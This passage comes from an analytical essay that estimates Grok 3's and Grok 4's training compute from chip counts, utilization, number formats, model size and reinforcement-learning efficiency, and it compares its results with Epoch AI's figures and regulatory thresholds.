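In May 2026, xAI's successor SpaceXAI leased all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, and Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts Anthropic's access at roughly 325,000 GPUs across the Colossus data centers, so the payment appears to cover more than Colossus 1.

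xAI leased out the cluster even though it trains its own models. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*, drawing on a report by the South Korean investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, attributed this to the cluster's mixture of chips. When different chips share a training job, the faster ones finish each step early and wait for the slower ones. A GB200 paired with H100s may therefore do little more work than an H100. Serving a finished model is easier to divide among different chips, because each group can answer requests without waiting for the rest.

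xAI had already trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 on the cluster, so the headline's claim that it "couldn't be used to train Grok" goes too far. *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026) describes a narrower problem, citing people familiar with the matter. SpaceX had wanted to train its largest models across three sites at once, but ran into delays connecting Colossus 1 to two others more than ten miles away. Aging network equipment and the mix of chips made the problem worse. Musk gave a simpler reason, quoted in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026), which was that the company had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

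These explanations can all be true of 2026, but they explain little about the earlier runs. Grok 3's pretraining used one building full of H100s, so slower chips couldn't slow down faster ones, and no chips had to wait for a distant site. The only other chips in Grok 4's cluster were H200s, which made up a quarter of the total and have the same peak arithmetic speed as H100s. As late as September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues still called Colossus 1 the largest fully operational "single-coherent cluster", excluding Google's.

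Tom's Hardware gives 11% utilization for xAI's GPUs, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google, and this 11% is the number most likely to mislead. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) traces it to The Information and applies it to all of xAI's chips. A company-wide average can be low because many chips are idle or serving few users, even if a large training run is using its own chips well. Using 11% instead of 40% for Grok 3 would cut the estimate of its training compute by a factor of 3.6, even though the 11% comes from a different year and covers a much larger collection of chips.

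## Converting GPU-hours into an estimate for Grok 3

The simplest estimate of Grok 3's pretraining compute assumes that 100,000 H100s worked on the run for 90 days in BF16 at 40% utilization. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, so the hardware formula gives

100,000 × 7.78e6 × 9.89e14 × 0.40 = 3.1e26 FLOP

This calculation uses 216 million GPU-hours, slightly more than the 200 million in press accounts. The chips would perform 7.1e26 FLOP in 200 million GPU-hours at their full BF16 speed, which no real run sustains. The total falls to 2.8e26 FLOP at 40% utilization and 2.1e26 at 30%.

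There are two outside estimates of Grok 3's training compute. The lower one, about 3e26 FLOP, comes from this same calculation with rounded inputs, and the higher one, 4.6e26 FLOP, is Epoch AI's. Both assume 100,000 H100s, so they differ mainly in how long they assume the chips ran and how fast.

Dividing a compute total by the chip time gives the average speed each chip would have needed. Over 90 days, 3.1e26 FLOP requires 396 teraFLOP/s per chip, and 4.6e26 FLOP requires nearly 600.

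### Why 40% is a reasonable utilization

Besides waiting for data, chips lose time to work that MFU doesn't count. Some developers save memory by throwing away intermediate results and calculating them again for the backward pass. MFU counts these calculations only once because the repeat is done to save memory and isn't required by the model's math.

Splitting a model among chips wastes more time. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, too little to train a model of Grok 3's class on one chip, so developers often divide the layers among groups of chips that work like stations on an assembly line. They cut each batch of text into pieces and send the pieces down the line. The last station has nothing to do until the first piece reaches it, and the first station later waits for the final piece to finish. With p stations and m pieces, the simplest schedule leaves each station idle for this share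 of the time:

(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With 16 stations and 64 pieces, the idle share is 19%. If the developer then quadruples the number of chips by running four times as many lines side by side, without using a larger batch, each line gets only 16 pieces and the idle share rises to 48%. Developers avoid most of this loss with larger batches and better schedules, but beyond a certain batch size, the extra text in each step doesn't help much.

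Breakdowns also become more frequent as a cluster grows. If a chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 1,000 has a failure about every two days, and a cluster of 100,000 has one every 26 minutes. After a failure, the run has to restart from its last saved copy and redo the work since then. If that takes three minutes each time, the larger cluster loses about 12% of its time, which reduces a utilization of 40% between failures to 35% over the whole run.

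These failure rates are invented, but xAI did have similar trouble. In his report on the Grok 3 launch, Buntz listed mismatched firmware, cable problems and transistors flipped by cosmic rays.

Published figures for two other H100 runs suggest what utilization a well-managed run can achieve. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, lists 41–42% utilization for Nemotron-4 340B, which NVIDIA trained on up to 6,144 H100s. The same table lists 3.8e25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, based on 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Buntz, citing Wikipedia, gives roughly 31 million GPU-hours for that model. These figures imply 34% utilization.

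| Run | H100s | Share of BF16 peak | Speed per chip (teraFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | Up to 6,144 | 41–42%, reported | About 410 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 34%, from total FLOP and GPU-hours | 340 |
| Grok 3, if 3.1e26 FLOP in 90 days | 100,000 | 40%, assumed | 396 |
| Grok 3, if 4.64e26 FLOP in 90 days | 100,000 | 60%, implied | 597 |
| Grok 3, if 4.64e26 FLOP in 200 million GPU-hours | 100,000 | 65%, implied | 644 |

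The figures for Nemotron and Llama may measure slightly different things. Developers usually calculate MFU from training steps that ran normally. Dividing total training compute by all GPU-hours also counts time lost to crashes and restarts, provided the GPU-hours include it. When the hardware formula starts from reserved chip time, it should use this lower utilization.

So 40% is reasonable for Grok 3 but perhaps slightly optimistic, because xAI was using six times as many chips as Meta had and had just rewritten part of its software. At 35%, the 90-day total falls from 3.1e26 to 2.7e26.

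### What Epoch AI's 4.6e26 requires

Epoch AI's entry for Grok 3 in *Compute-intensive models* estimates its training compute at 4.64e26 FLOP and lists the hardware as 100,000 H100 SXM GPUs. The estimate is based on the training time on that cluster and xAI's statement that Grok 3 took around 15 times the compute of Grok 2. The entry refers readers to a separate document for the full calculation and doesn't itself give the number of days, the number format or the utilization.

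The total nevertheless limits what those assumptions can be. For any given chip time, 4.64e26 FLOP requires a certain share of the chips' peak speed:

| GPU-hours | Where the number comes from | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | Press reports about Grok 3 | 65% | 33% |
| 216 million | 100,000 chips for 90 days | 60% | 30% |
| 246 million | Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 | 53% | 26% |
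| 293 million | 100,000 chips for 122 days | 44% | 22% |

The BF16 reading is hard to believe if the run took 200 million GPU-hours, because xAI's utilization would then have exceeded the 56.5% that Google achieved with LaMDA on a far smaller cluster. With BF16, utilization falls within Epoch AI's usual range of 30–50% only if the run used nearly all the chip time available between Musk's announcement of the cluster and the end of pretraining.

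Epoch AI probably did not assume such a long run, given its figure for Grok 4. It estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and says it scaled this number up from what it knew of Grok 3's training. If the two estimates are consistent, Grok 3 must have used fewer than 246 million H100-hours, so training in BF16 would have required more than 53% utilization.

FP8 fits much better. 100,000 chips running for 90 days at 30% of FP8 peak give 4.62e26 FLOP, within 1% of the published figure. Other combinations of days and utilization also match, so Epoch AI may not have done this exact calculation. It may also have relied more on xAI's multiple than on chip time, since 15 times Grok 2's compute is already close to the published figure. It is unclear from the published entry whether Epoch AI assumed BF16 or FP8, but FP8 is easier to reconcile with its method.

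Training after January could account for part of the gap between 3.1e26 and 4.64e26 FLOP, because Epoch AI includes later training stages in its totals, while the 90-day calculation covers only pretraining. About 46 days passed between the end of pretraining and the launch. If 100,000 H100s had spent all of them on RL for Grok 3 at 10% utilization, which is within the range Denain and Wu assume for RL, they would have added 3.9e25 FLOP, only about a quarter of the gap. Even that estimate is generous, because it assumes the RL run had 100,000 chips from the first day.

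Epoch AI rates its estimate "Confident", meaning within a factor of 3, which gives a range of about 1.5e26 to 1.4e27. An estimate of 3e26 falls within that range. The top of the range is implausible because every chip in Colossus would have had to run at two thirds of its peak FP8 throughput for the full 122 days.

The rating looks generous. Epoch AI's documentation gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained on a single chip for a week. Its developers didn't report the number format, which could change the compute by a factor of four, and that is enough to put the model in the "Likely" category, with a margin of a factor of 10. Grok 3's number format and exact training time are both unreported. Perhaps xAI's multiple persuaded Epoch AI that the margin was narrower. Still, Epoch AI elsewhere gives Grok 3 the same "high-precision" label as Llama 3.1 405B, though the evidence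 for Grok 3 is clearly much weaker, since Meta published both the parameter and token counts for Llama.

### BF16 or FP8

xAI has not published the number format it used to pretrain Grok 3. An analyst working from GPU-hours therefore has to choose a format, and the choice can double the answer.

A model with a given number of active parameters, trained on a given number of tokens, takes the same number of operations whether or not it is trained in FP8. FP8's shorter numbers let the chips finish sooner, or let the developer fit a larger run into the same three months. Someone who knew the parameter and token counts could therefore estimate the compute without knowing the format.

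FP8 also rarely makes a whole run twice as fast. Eight bits can represent only 256 values, so developers rescale groups of numbers to make good use of those values and keep calculations that are more sensitive to rounding in a longer format. Chips also spend time waiting for one another in either format.

As a simplified example, suppose 100 seconds of BF16 training at 40% utilization consist of 40 seconds of arithmetic at peak speed and 60 seconds of everything else. FP8 cuts the arithmetic to 20 seconds. If the other 60 seconds stay the same, the work now takes 80 seconds, so the run is only 1.25 times as fast. Utilization falls to 25% of the FP8 peak, and 200 million GPU-hours give 3.6e26 FLOP.

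To double the speed, xAI would also have had to halve the other 60 seconds. Some of that time does shrink, because the chips move less data when each number takes up half the space. Reaching 4.64e26 FLOP in 200 million GPU-hours would require cutting the 60 seconds by about a third, to 41 seconds, which is possible. But applying an ordinary BF16 utilization of 40% to the FP8 peak assumes the full doubling, so it would be too generous unless xAI had removed a great deal of overhead.

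Analysts differ on what to assume when a developer doesn't report its number format. Denain and Wu assume BF16 unless the developer says it trained in FP8. Epoch AI guesses from the developer and the year. In its worked example, it assumed a 16-bit format and 30% utilization for ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model, because OpenAI reported neither. Such a guess is less reliable for a run in late 2024, because the H100 supports both BF16 and FP8, and developers had a good reason to try FP8, which is faster.

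The number format in which a company later serves a model isn't much help either, because converting a finished model to a lower-precision format is much easier than training it in one. According to *Compute-intensive models*, NVIDIA designed Nemotron-4 340B to fit on a single eight-GPU server when running in FP8, but the table measures its training utilization against 989 teraFLOP/s, the BF16 peak.

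xAI was in a hurry and may have used FP8 because it could have saved weeks. But the team was already struggling to keep an unusually large cluster synchronized, and FP8's lower precision would have added another possible source of trouble, which favors BF16. Neither argument is strong. BF16 is the better default for a hardware estimate because it doesn't require assuming an engineering success that xAI hasn't disclosed, but an estimate that excludes FP8 entirely would look too certain.

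### The memo that reported 11% utilization

The 11% utilization reported for xAI in 2026 comes from an internal memo that Business Insider reported on first. The Information, citing a person who had seen the memo, wrote that the figure covered recent weeks and roughly 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that 11% was appallingly low, although most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%.

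At 11% utilization, Grok 3's training would have used 8.5e25 FLOP if 100,000 chips ran for 90 days, or 7.8e25 FLOP if it took 200 million GPU-hours. Either total is less than three times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2, although Musk claimed a tenfold increase. The cluster would have needed about 319 days to reach 3e26 FLOP at that utilization, but xAI had announced the cluster only 122 days before pretraining ended.

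The 11% figure is a company-wide average from 2026, so it may not describe Grok 3's pretraining. The Information explained that training can be "bursty" because researchers use many chips for an experiment, then leave them idle while they study the results and decide what to try next. Denain and Wu list other causes of low utilization in research, including failed jobs, debugging and the wait between runs.

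For example, suppose a company's main training run uses 10% of its chip time at 40% utilization, and the other 90% averages 7.8%. The company's overall utilization is then 11%. Close to 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending went to final training runs in 2024, so a company's average can easily be low even when its main run uses chips efficiently. The average could be lower still if the memo included chips reserved for serving users. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Colossus 1 may have had more capacity than Grok's users needed by 2026.

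The meaning of the 11% figure also depends on which peak speed xAI used as the denominator. If the memo compared the chips' output with their FP8 peak, 11% would equal 22% of the BF16 peak. The Information's article doesn't specify the number format.

The comparison with other companies has a similar problem. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gives 43% for Meta and 46% for Google, and a typical range of 35–45%. These look more like results from individual training runs than averages for every chip the companies own. If so, the article compares xAI's overall average with its competitors' best-organized jobs.

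But the memo may still be relevant to Grok 3. Wccftech attributes xAI's long idle times to immature networking and training software, and says the company was aiming for 50% utilization. If the software was still weak in 2026, it probably wasn't strong in late 2024 either, so it is reasonable to consider utilization somewhat below 30% for Grok 3. At 25%, for example, 200 million GPU-hours would give 1.8e26 FLOP. Assuming a figure as low as 11% would require evidence about the run itself.

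### How far each assumption moves the total

The next table shows Grok 3's pretraining compute in units of 1e26 FLOP. The first row uses 150 million GPU-hours, a deliberately low figure that nobody has reported.

| GPU-hours | 11% of BF16 peak | 30% of BF16 peak | 40% of BF16 peak | 50% of BF16 peak | 30% of FP8 peak | 40% of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
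| 200 million | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 216 million | 0.8 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| 293 million | 1.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 8.3 |

Varying utilization within the ordinary range of 30–50% changes the total by a factor of 1.7. The number of GPU-hours changes it by a factor of about 2 between the first and last rows, or less than 1.5 if the reported 200 million is the minimum. Switching from BF16 to FP8 at the same utilization doubles the total. Using the memo's 11% utilization has the largest effect.

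Some entries are more likely than others. The bottom row assumes that no chips were used for experiments or for the smaller version of Grok 3, and the last column combines FP8 with a utilization that few developers reach even in BF16. Based only on the evidence about chips and time, the most likely range is 2e26 to 3e26. Epoch AI's 4.6e26 is possible, but it would require FP8 or an unusually long and efficient run.

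Even the smallest total in the table, 5.9e25 FLOP before rounding, is 1.5 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and almost six times the 1e25 FLOP at which the EU's AI Act treats a model as posing "systemic risks". No entry reaches 1e27. The hardware evidence is therefore enough to place Grok 3 well above the largest openly documented runs of 2024, but not to choose between 3e26 and 4.6e26.

### Did Grok 3 pass 1e26 FLOP?

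Grok 3's training compute probably exceeded 1e26 FLOP, because only a very inefficient run would have stayed below that. At 200 million GPU-hours, the total passes 1e26 if utilization was above 14% of the BF16 peak. At 150 million GPU-hours, the required utilization is 19%, still far below that of the Nemotron and Llama runs.

Grok 3 could also have fallen below the threshold if the reported GPU-hours are far too high. The 40 million GPU-hours implied by Sharma's electricity figure would give only 5.7e25 FLOP at 40% utilization. But this would mean the main run used less than a seventh of the GPU-hours available on the cluster, which xAI had built in a rush to train this model.

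According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Grok 3 was the first model in its data with estimated training compute above 1e26 FLOP. The data include only publicly known models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate, so another model may have passed 1e26 FLOP earlier. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro both came out before Grok 3, and Epoch AI gives no total for either. Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch AI expected about 30 models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

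California uses the same number in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 1e26 integer or floating-point operations. Developers of such models must publish a transparency report when they release a new one and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

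The law took effect on 1 January 2026, more than ten months after Grok 3's launch, so xAI didn't need a transparency report for that release. Grok 3's training run still matters because the law defines frontier developers to include companies that have already trained a model above the threshold. The law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, so a company can't stay below the threshold by reporting only pretraining.

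## Checking the Grok 3 estimate against Grok 2 and model size

The hardware estimate of 2e26 to 3e26 FLOP for Grok 3's pretraining depends on how xAI used Colossus. Two other methods don't require the Colossus chip count: one multiplies Grok 2's training compute by the ratio xAI gave, and the other starts from Grok 3's parameter count. Both also rely on weak inputs, but not the same ones as the hardware estimate.

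Multiplying Epoch AI's estimate of 3.0e25 FLOP for Grok 2 by ten to fifteen gives 3.0e26 to 4.5e26 FLOP for Grok 3, roughly the span of the two outside estimates. If Grok 2 took only half the compute Epoch AI estimates, the result for Grok 3 would also be half as large.

### How much compute Grok 2 used

Epoch AI's table of models lists 3.0e25 FLOP for Grok 2 but doesn't show the arithmetic behind that figure. In BF16 at 40% utilization, that much compute takes about 21 million H100-hours. The number of days depends on the number of chips, and Musk gave two very different chip counts.

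In spring 2024, while xAI was still training Grok 2, Elon Musk told the head of Norway's wealth fund that the model took about 20,000 H100s, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Elon Musk*. That July, The Decoder's *Elon Musk delays Grok 2 AI model to August* (2024) reported that xAI had leased 24,000 H100s from the cloud company Oracle.

The reported number of chips had fallen by the Grok 3 launch. In Business Today's *The Birth of Grok-3*, an engineer recalls that cooling and power problems left barely 8,000 chips running at a time, and Musk says it was more like 6,500 "effective GPUs running at 80 percent efficiency". The article dramatizes the launch, describing a gasping crowd, so its quotations may be inexact. The figures are roughly consistent, though, since 80% of 8,000 is 6,400. The 80% is therefore probably the share of chips in working order rather than MFU, and the 6,500 already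 accounts for it.

| H100s | Where the number comes from | Days needed for 3.0e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | Leased from Oracle | 37 |
| 20,000 | Musk, during training | 44 |
| 8,000 | xAI engineer, after training | 110 |
| 6,500 | Musk, after training | 135 |

The later numbers are more believable. By then the speakers knew how the run had gone, and they were admitting to a problem.

With so few chips, reaching 3.0e25 FLOP is possible but requires a long run. xAI expected to finish a training phase by May, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk says the next-generation Grok 3 model will require 100,000 Nvidia*. By 10 July, the company was fine-tuning and debugging the model. A 135-day run would have had to start by late February to finish by then. xAI may have started earlier or brought more chips online during the run.

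A chart in xAI's presentation also gives some support for 3.0e25. It placed Grok 2 slightly above OpenAI's GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at 2.1e25 FLOP. But OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training compute, so xAI was presumably relying on an outside estimate as well.

### Whether the multiples count operations

Dividing Colossus's 100,000 chips by Musk's 6,500 gives 15.4, which is probably where his "15" came from. That would explain why Buntz applied the figure to the supercomputer and not to the training run.

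If Grok 2 took 135 days on 6,500 chips and Grok 3 took 90 days on 100,000, Grok 3 used 15.4 times as many chips for two thirds as long, or about ten times the GPU-hours. At equal utilization, that is also about ten times the compute. The "10" and "15" could therefore both be right, with "15" referring to the number of chips and "10" to the compute used in the run. These durations are assumptions, but similar ones would also reconcile the two numbers.

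The factor of 10 is also somewhat uncertain. On 21 September 2024, Musk posted that Grok 3 was training with "10X, soon 20X the compute of Grok 2". The run had more than three months to go, so he was almost certainly describing the cluster, which xAI planned to double. In January, he wrote that pretraining was complete with "10X more compute". Shilov quotes that post as a statement about the finished run, which is the natural reading, but Musk may have been repeating his earlier comparison.

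Epoch AI made its estimate of 4.6e26 by multiplying Grok 2's compute by fifteen, so the close match between the two figures is also little evidence that the estimate is right. The estimate of 3e26 has the same problem to a lesser degree. Its supporters cite the tenfold ratio and note that 100,000 H100s could do that much computation in about three months. The ratio and the hardware agree, but the analyst had some freedom to choose the number of days.

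### What the Grok 2 weights imply

xAI released Grok 2's weights, the values of its parameters, in August 2025. Musk called the release Grok 2.5, but according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, the files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face carry the name Grok 2. This allows a check with the parameter formula.

The model page, xAI's *Grok 2*, lists 269.5 billion parameters. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* gives 268 billion, with eight experts. The compute depends on the active parameters, which can be worked out from the configuration file that comes with the weights. The model has 64 layers, and each contains:

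| Part of a layer | Parameters | Active for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, which relates tokens to one another | 0.15 billion | 0.15 billion |
| A block that processes every token | 0.81 billion | 0.81 billion |
| Eight experts, two of them used per token | 3.22 billion | 0.81 billion |

Multiplying by 64 and adding 2.1 billion parameters for converting tokens into the model's internal numbers and back gives a total of 269.5 billion, which matches the model page. The same calculation shows that Grok 2 uses about 115 billion parameters for each token, or 43% of the total, which is a large share for a mixture-of-experts model.

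Epoch AI's compute figure then implies

3.0e25 / (6 × 1.15e11) = 4.3e13, or about 43 trillion tokens

Forty-three trillion tokens is a lot for early 2024. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI's total for Nemotron-4 340B works out to about 9 trillion. xAI could have reached 43 trillion by repeating the same text several times, but it would have trained on nearly three times as many tokens as Meta with half as many working chips.

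| Tokens used for Grok 2 | Grok 2 compute (FLOP) | Grok 3 at 10 times | Grok 3 at 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.6 trillion, as for Llama 3.1 | 1.1e25 | 1.1e26 | 1.6e26 |
| 30 trillion | 2.1e25 | 2.1e26 | 3.1e26 |
| 43 trillion | 3.0e25 | 3.0e26 | 4.5e26 |

So 3.0e25 looks somewhat high for Grok 2. A figure of about 2e25 would need only 29 trillion tokens and about 73 days on 8,000 chips, which fits more easily into the first half of 2024, and it would still be close to the estimate for GPT-4. Multiplying 2e25 by ten gives 2e26, the bottom of the range from the hardware calculation, and multiplying it by fifteen gives 3e26, the top. 3.0e25 is still possible, since xAI has never said how much text it used. But if that figure is wrong, it is more likely to be too high than too low, and so is any estimate for Grok 3 that multiplies it.

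### Grok 3's three trillion parameters

At an investment conference on 14 November 2025, Musk said that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, whereas "Grok 3 and 4 are based on a 3 trillion parameter model". The quotation comes from The Singju Post's *Fireside Chat Elon Musk at Ron Baron's 32nd Baron Investment Conference*, a transcript with some garbled passages. The 3 trillion figure was probably transcribed correctly, because IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* also reported that Grok 5 would be double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4.

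*Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* puts Grok 4 at only 1.7 trillion parameters. Musk is in a better position to know, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the size of the older models in a remark meant to show how much larger the next one would be. If the smaller figure were correct, the token counts below would be about 1.8 times as high.

Musk didn't say how many of Grok 3's 3 trillion parameters are active, and the parameter formula needs that number. When xAI released Grok-1, it said that 25% of the model's 314 billion parameters were active for any one token. Grok 2's share was 43%. Other developers have used much smaller shares. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or under 6%. One eighth would be a moderate guess for Grok 3, and one quarter would match Grok-1.

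With one eighth active, the model has 375 billion active parameters, and 3e26 FLOP implies

3e26 / (6 × 3.75e11) = 1.33e14, or about 133 trillion tokens

Other combinations give these token counts, in trillions:

| Active share of 3 trillion | Active parameters | 2e26 FLOP | 3e26 FLOP | 4.6e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 375 billion | 89 | 133 | 204 |
| One quarter, as in Grok-1 | 750 billion | 44 | 67 | 102 |
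| 43%, as in Grok 2 | 1.28 trillion | 26 | 39 | 60 |

### How plausible the token counts are

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. At a typical four tokens for every three words, that is nearly 670 trillion tokens, so even 204 trillion would not exhaust it. But developers discard most of the web text they collect because it is of little use for training. xAI is unlikely to have had 133 trillion tokens of good, distinct text in late 2024, more than eight times what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 earlier that year.

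Training Grok 3 didn't require that many distinct tokens. Training on the same good text a few times works almost as well as training on new text, although the benefit fades with more passes. With four passes, 67 trillion training tokens would take about 17 trillion distinct tokens, only slightly more than Meta's collection, while 133 trillion would take about 33 trillion and 204 trillion would take 51 trillion. According to Buntz, Musk also said that xAI trained Grok 3 on synthetic data, and text written by other models adds to the supply.

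The ratio of tokens to parameters is a weak objection to the estimate. With 133 trillion tokens and 375 billion active parameters, Grok 3 would have been trained on about 355 tokens per active parameter, compared with 39 for Llama 3.1 405B. But DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is 400 per active parameter. Developers accept high ratios because a model with fewer active parameters costs less to run. However, 133 trillion tokens is an unusually large amount of text.

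A larger active share would remove the problem, but xAI's prices are weak evidence against the largest share. xAI charged $15 per million output tokens when it began selling API access to Grok 3. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so with 1.28 trillion active parameters, a million tokens would take 2.6e18 FLOP, or about 7 H100-hours at 10% utilization. At roughly $2 per H100-hour, about the rental price Epoch AI assumes, xAI would spend $14 to earn $15. The cost falls to about $8 if one quarter of the parameters are active, and to about $4 if one eighth are. The utilization is a guess, and AI companies sometimes sell at a loss, so this is only a hint that Grok 3 is sparser than Grok 2.

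If one quarter of the model's parameters were active for each token, 3e26 FLOP is reasonable, while 4.6e26 requires about 100 trillion tokens, which seems unlikely. If one eighth were active, even 3e26 requires heavy repetition or a lot of synthetic text, and 2e26 becomes easier to believe. The model's size therefore favors the lower estimate of Grok 3's compute over Epoch AI's, but only mildly, because nobody outside xAI can determine the active share or the number of training tokens.

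More disclosure may not help much in estimating the number of training tokens. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but they only have to report broad size bands, and the top band for text is anything over 10 trillion tokens. Maynard, in *Grok 4.5 AI Act training data*, found six of 11 models in that band, including Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and an open model with only three billion parameters. A similar summary for Grok 3 would not show whether it was trained on 40 trillion tokens or 200 trillion.

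Grok 3's weights would reveal its active share. When xAI released Grok 2's weights, Musk promised that Grok 3's would follow in about six months. In February 2026, he answered "Yes" when someone on X asked whether xAI would release them, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open-source Grok 3 model* (2026). xAI doesn't appear to have released them since. Even if it does, the training token count will probably stay unknown, because it can't be determined from the weights and xAI didn't publish Grok 2's count when it released that model's weights.

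### Cost and electricity are not separate evidence

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and about 750 million liters of water, and caused emissions equivalent to 150,000 tons of carbon dioxide. It calculated all four figures from the same assumed 246 million H100-hours, so they are not independent evidence for its compute estimate.

The electricity figure starts with the H100's maximum power of 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.03 for other computing equipment, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about three quarters because chips rarely draw their maximum:

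246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 = about 315 million kWh

Epoch AI rounds this to 310 gigawatt-hours. The water and emissions estimates follow from the electricity use. Generating power from natural gas consumes about 158 gallons of water per megawatt-hour, and the data center itself uses another 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour. Each kilowatt-hour also adds 0.49 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Halving the number of H100-hours would halve all of these results, and they would look just as believable.

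Epoch AI calculated the cost of the run in two ways, and both gave $490 million. One multiplies 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour. The other estimates how much value the chips lost during the run and adds the cost of electricity. The agreement suggests the rental price is realistic, since owning the chips would have cost about the same. It doesn't confirm the number of H100-hours, because both methods use that figure.

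An electricity meter reading from Colossus would be evidence that doesn't depend on assumed GPU-hours. It would cover every job in the building, so it would set an upper limit on the training run's electricity use. Converting that limit to FLOP would still require knowing the utilization and the number format.

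## Estimating what reinforcement learning added in Grok 4

Grok 4's training compute is its pretraining, probably the same as Grok 3's, plus the reinforcement learning (RL) that followed. The hardware calculation for Grok 3 gave about 3.1e26 FLOP for pretraining. xAI says it ran RL "at pretraining scale", which could mean that RL doubled that number or raised it by only a fifth, depending mostly on how many operations a chip performs in an hour of RL.

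### Why an hour of RL yields fewer operations

*TAILROLL* (2026), a paper on speeding up RL training, describes the cycle that RL repeats. The model generates answers to a batch of problems. The system then scores the answers, adjusts the model's parameters, and sends the new parameters to the chips that generate answers. The first step, called rollout, usually takes the most time.

In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can work on thousands of tokens of a document at once. In rollout, the model has to generate tokens one at a time because each depends on the ones before it, so an answer of 20,000 tokens takes 20,000 passes through the model.

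The chips have to read the active parameters from memory on every pass. Each parameter takes two bytes in BF16 and is used for two operations, so a chip working on a single answer performs one operation per byte it reads. An H100 can do 9.89e14 operations per second but can read only about 3.35e12 bytes per second. It needs about 295 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, so a single answer would use about 0.3% of its peak speed.

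Developers therefore generate many answers at once, so that each parameter the chip reads serves several of them. The gain is limited because, for every new token, the chip must also read the KV cache, a record of the earlier tokens in that answer. Each answer has its own cache, which grows as the answer gets longer, so a bigger batch doesn't reduce the amount of cache read per answer. In a mixture-of-experts model, different answers also go to different experts, so each expert's parameters serve only part of the batch.

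*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a paper on running finished models efficiently, describes a workload with 64 answers in a batch and only about 11 operations per byte. On Nvidia's H20, a chip with slow arithmetic for its memory speed, the workload reaches 12% of peak when it uses 80% of the memory bandwidth. An H100 has much faster arithmetic, so at the same 80% bandwidth use it would reach about 3% of its BF16 peak. An H200, which has faster memory than the H100, would reach about 4%.

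Grok 4's size makes rollout even harder. Musk said the model has three trillion parameters, which take up 3 terabytes in FP8. A server with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes of GPU memory, so one copy of the model needs at least five servers, before counting the KV caches, and data moves more slowly between servers than within one. Nvidia's GB200 systems use fast links to connect about 13 terabytes of GPU memory in one rack, but according to Epoch AI, the ones at Colossus date from after Grok 4's release.

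Chips also wait for the longest answers. In the runs that *History Rhymes* (2025) analyzed, the update couldn't start until the last answer in the batch was complete, and in one step the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout. *AdaFloor* (2026) recorded a rollout of a 30-billion-parameter model on 16 processors, which spent a third of their time waiting for stragglers. Utilization was 14.8% during generation and 2.0% during the wait, for an average of 10.6%, although the paper's definition of utilization may differ slightly from MFU.

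Some developers avoid part of the waiting by running the update step on finished answers while other chips continue generating. According to *TAILROLL*, this still leaves idle time while the system collects each batch. The update step can also run out of finished answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions this limit for the model's post-training.

### From rollout time to utilization

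Rollout takes most of the time but accounts for a minority of the operations. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two operations per active parameter to generate a token and six to train on it, or eight in total. Some methods also run every answer through a second, fixed copy of the model to keep the trained one from drifting too far from it, which brings the total to ten.

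These counts make it possible to estimate the utilization of the whole RL stage from the share of time that rollout takes. Suppose the update step runs at 40% utilization, like pretraining, and fills all the remaining time. It performs six of every eight operations, so

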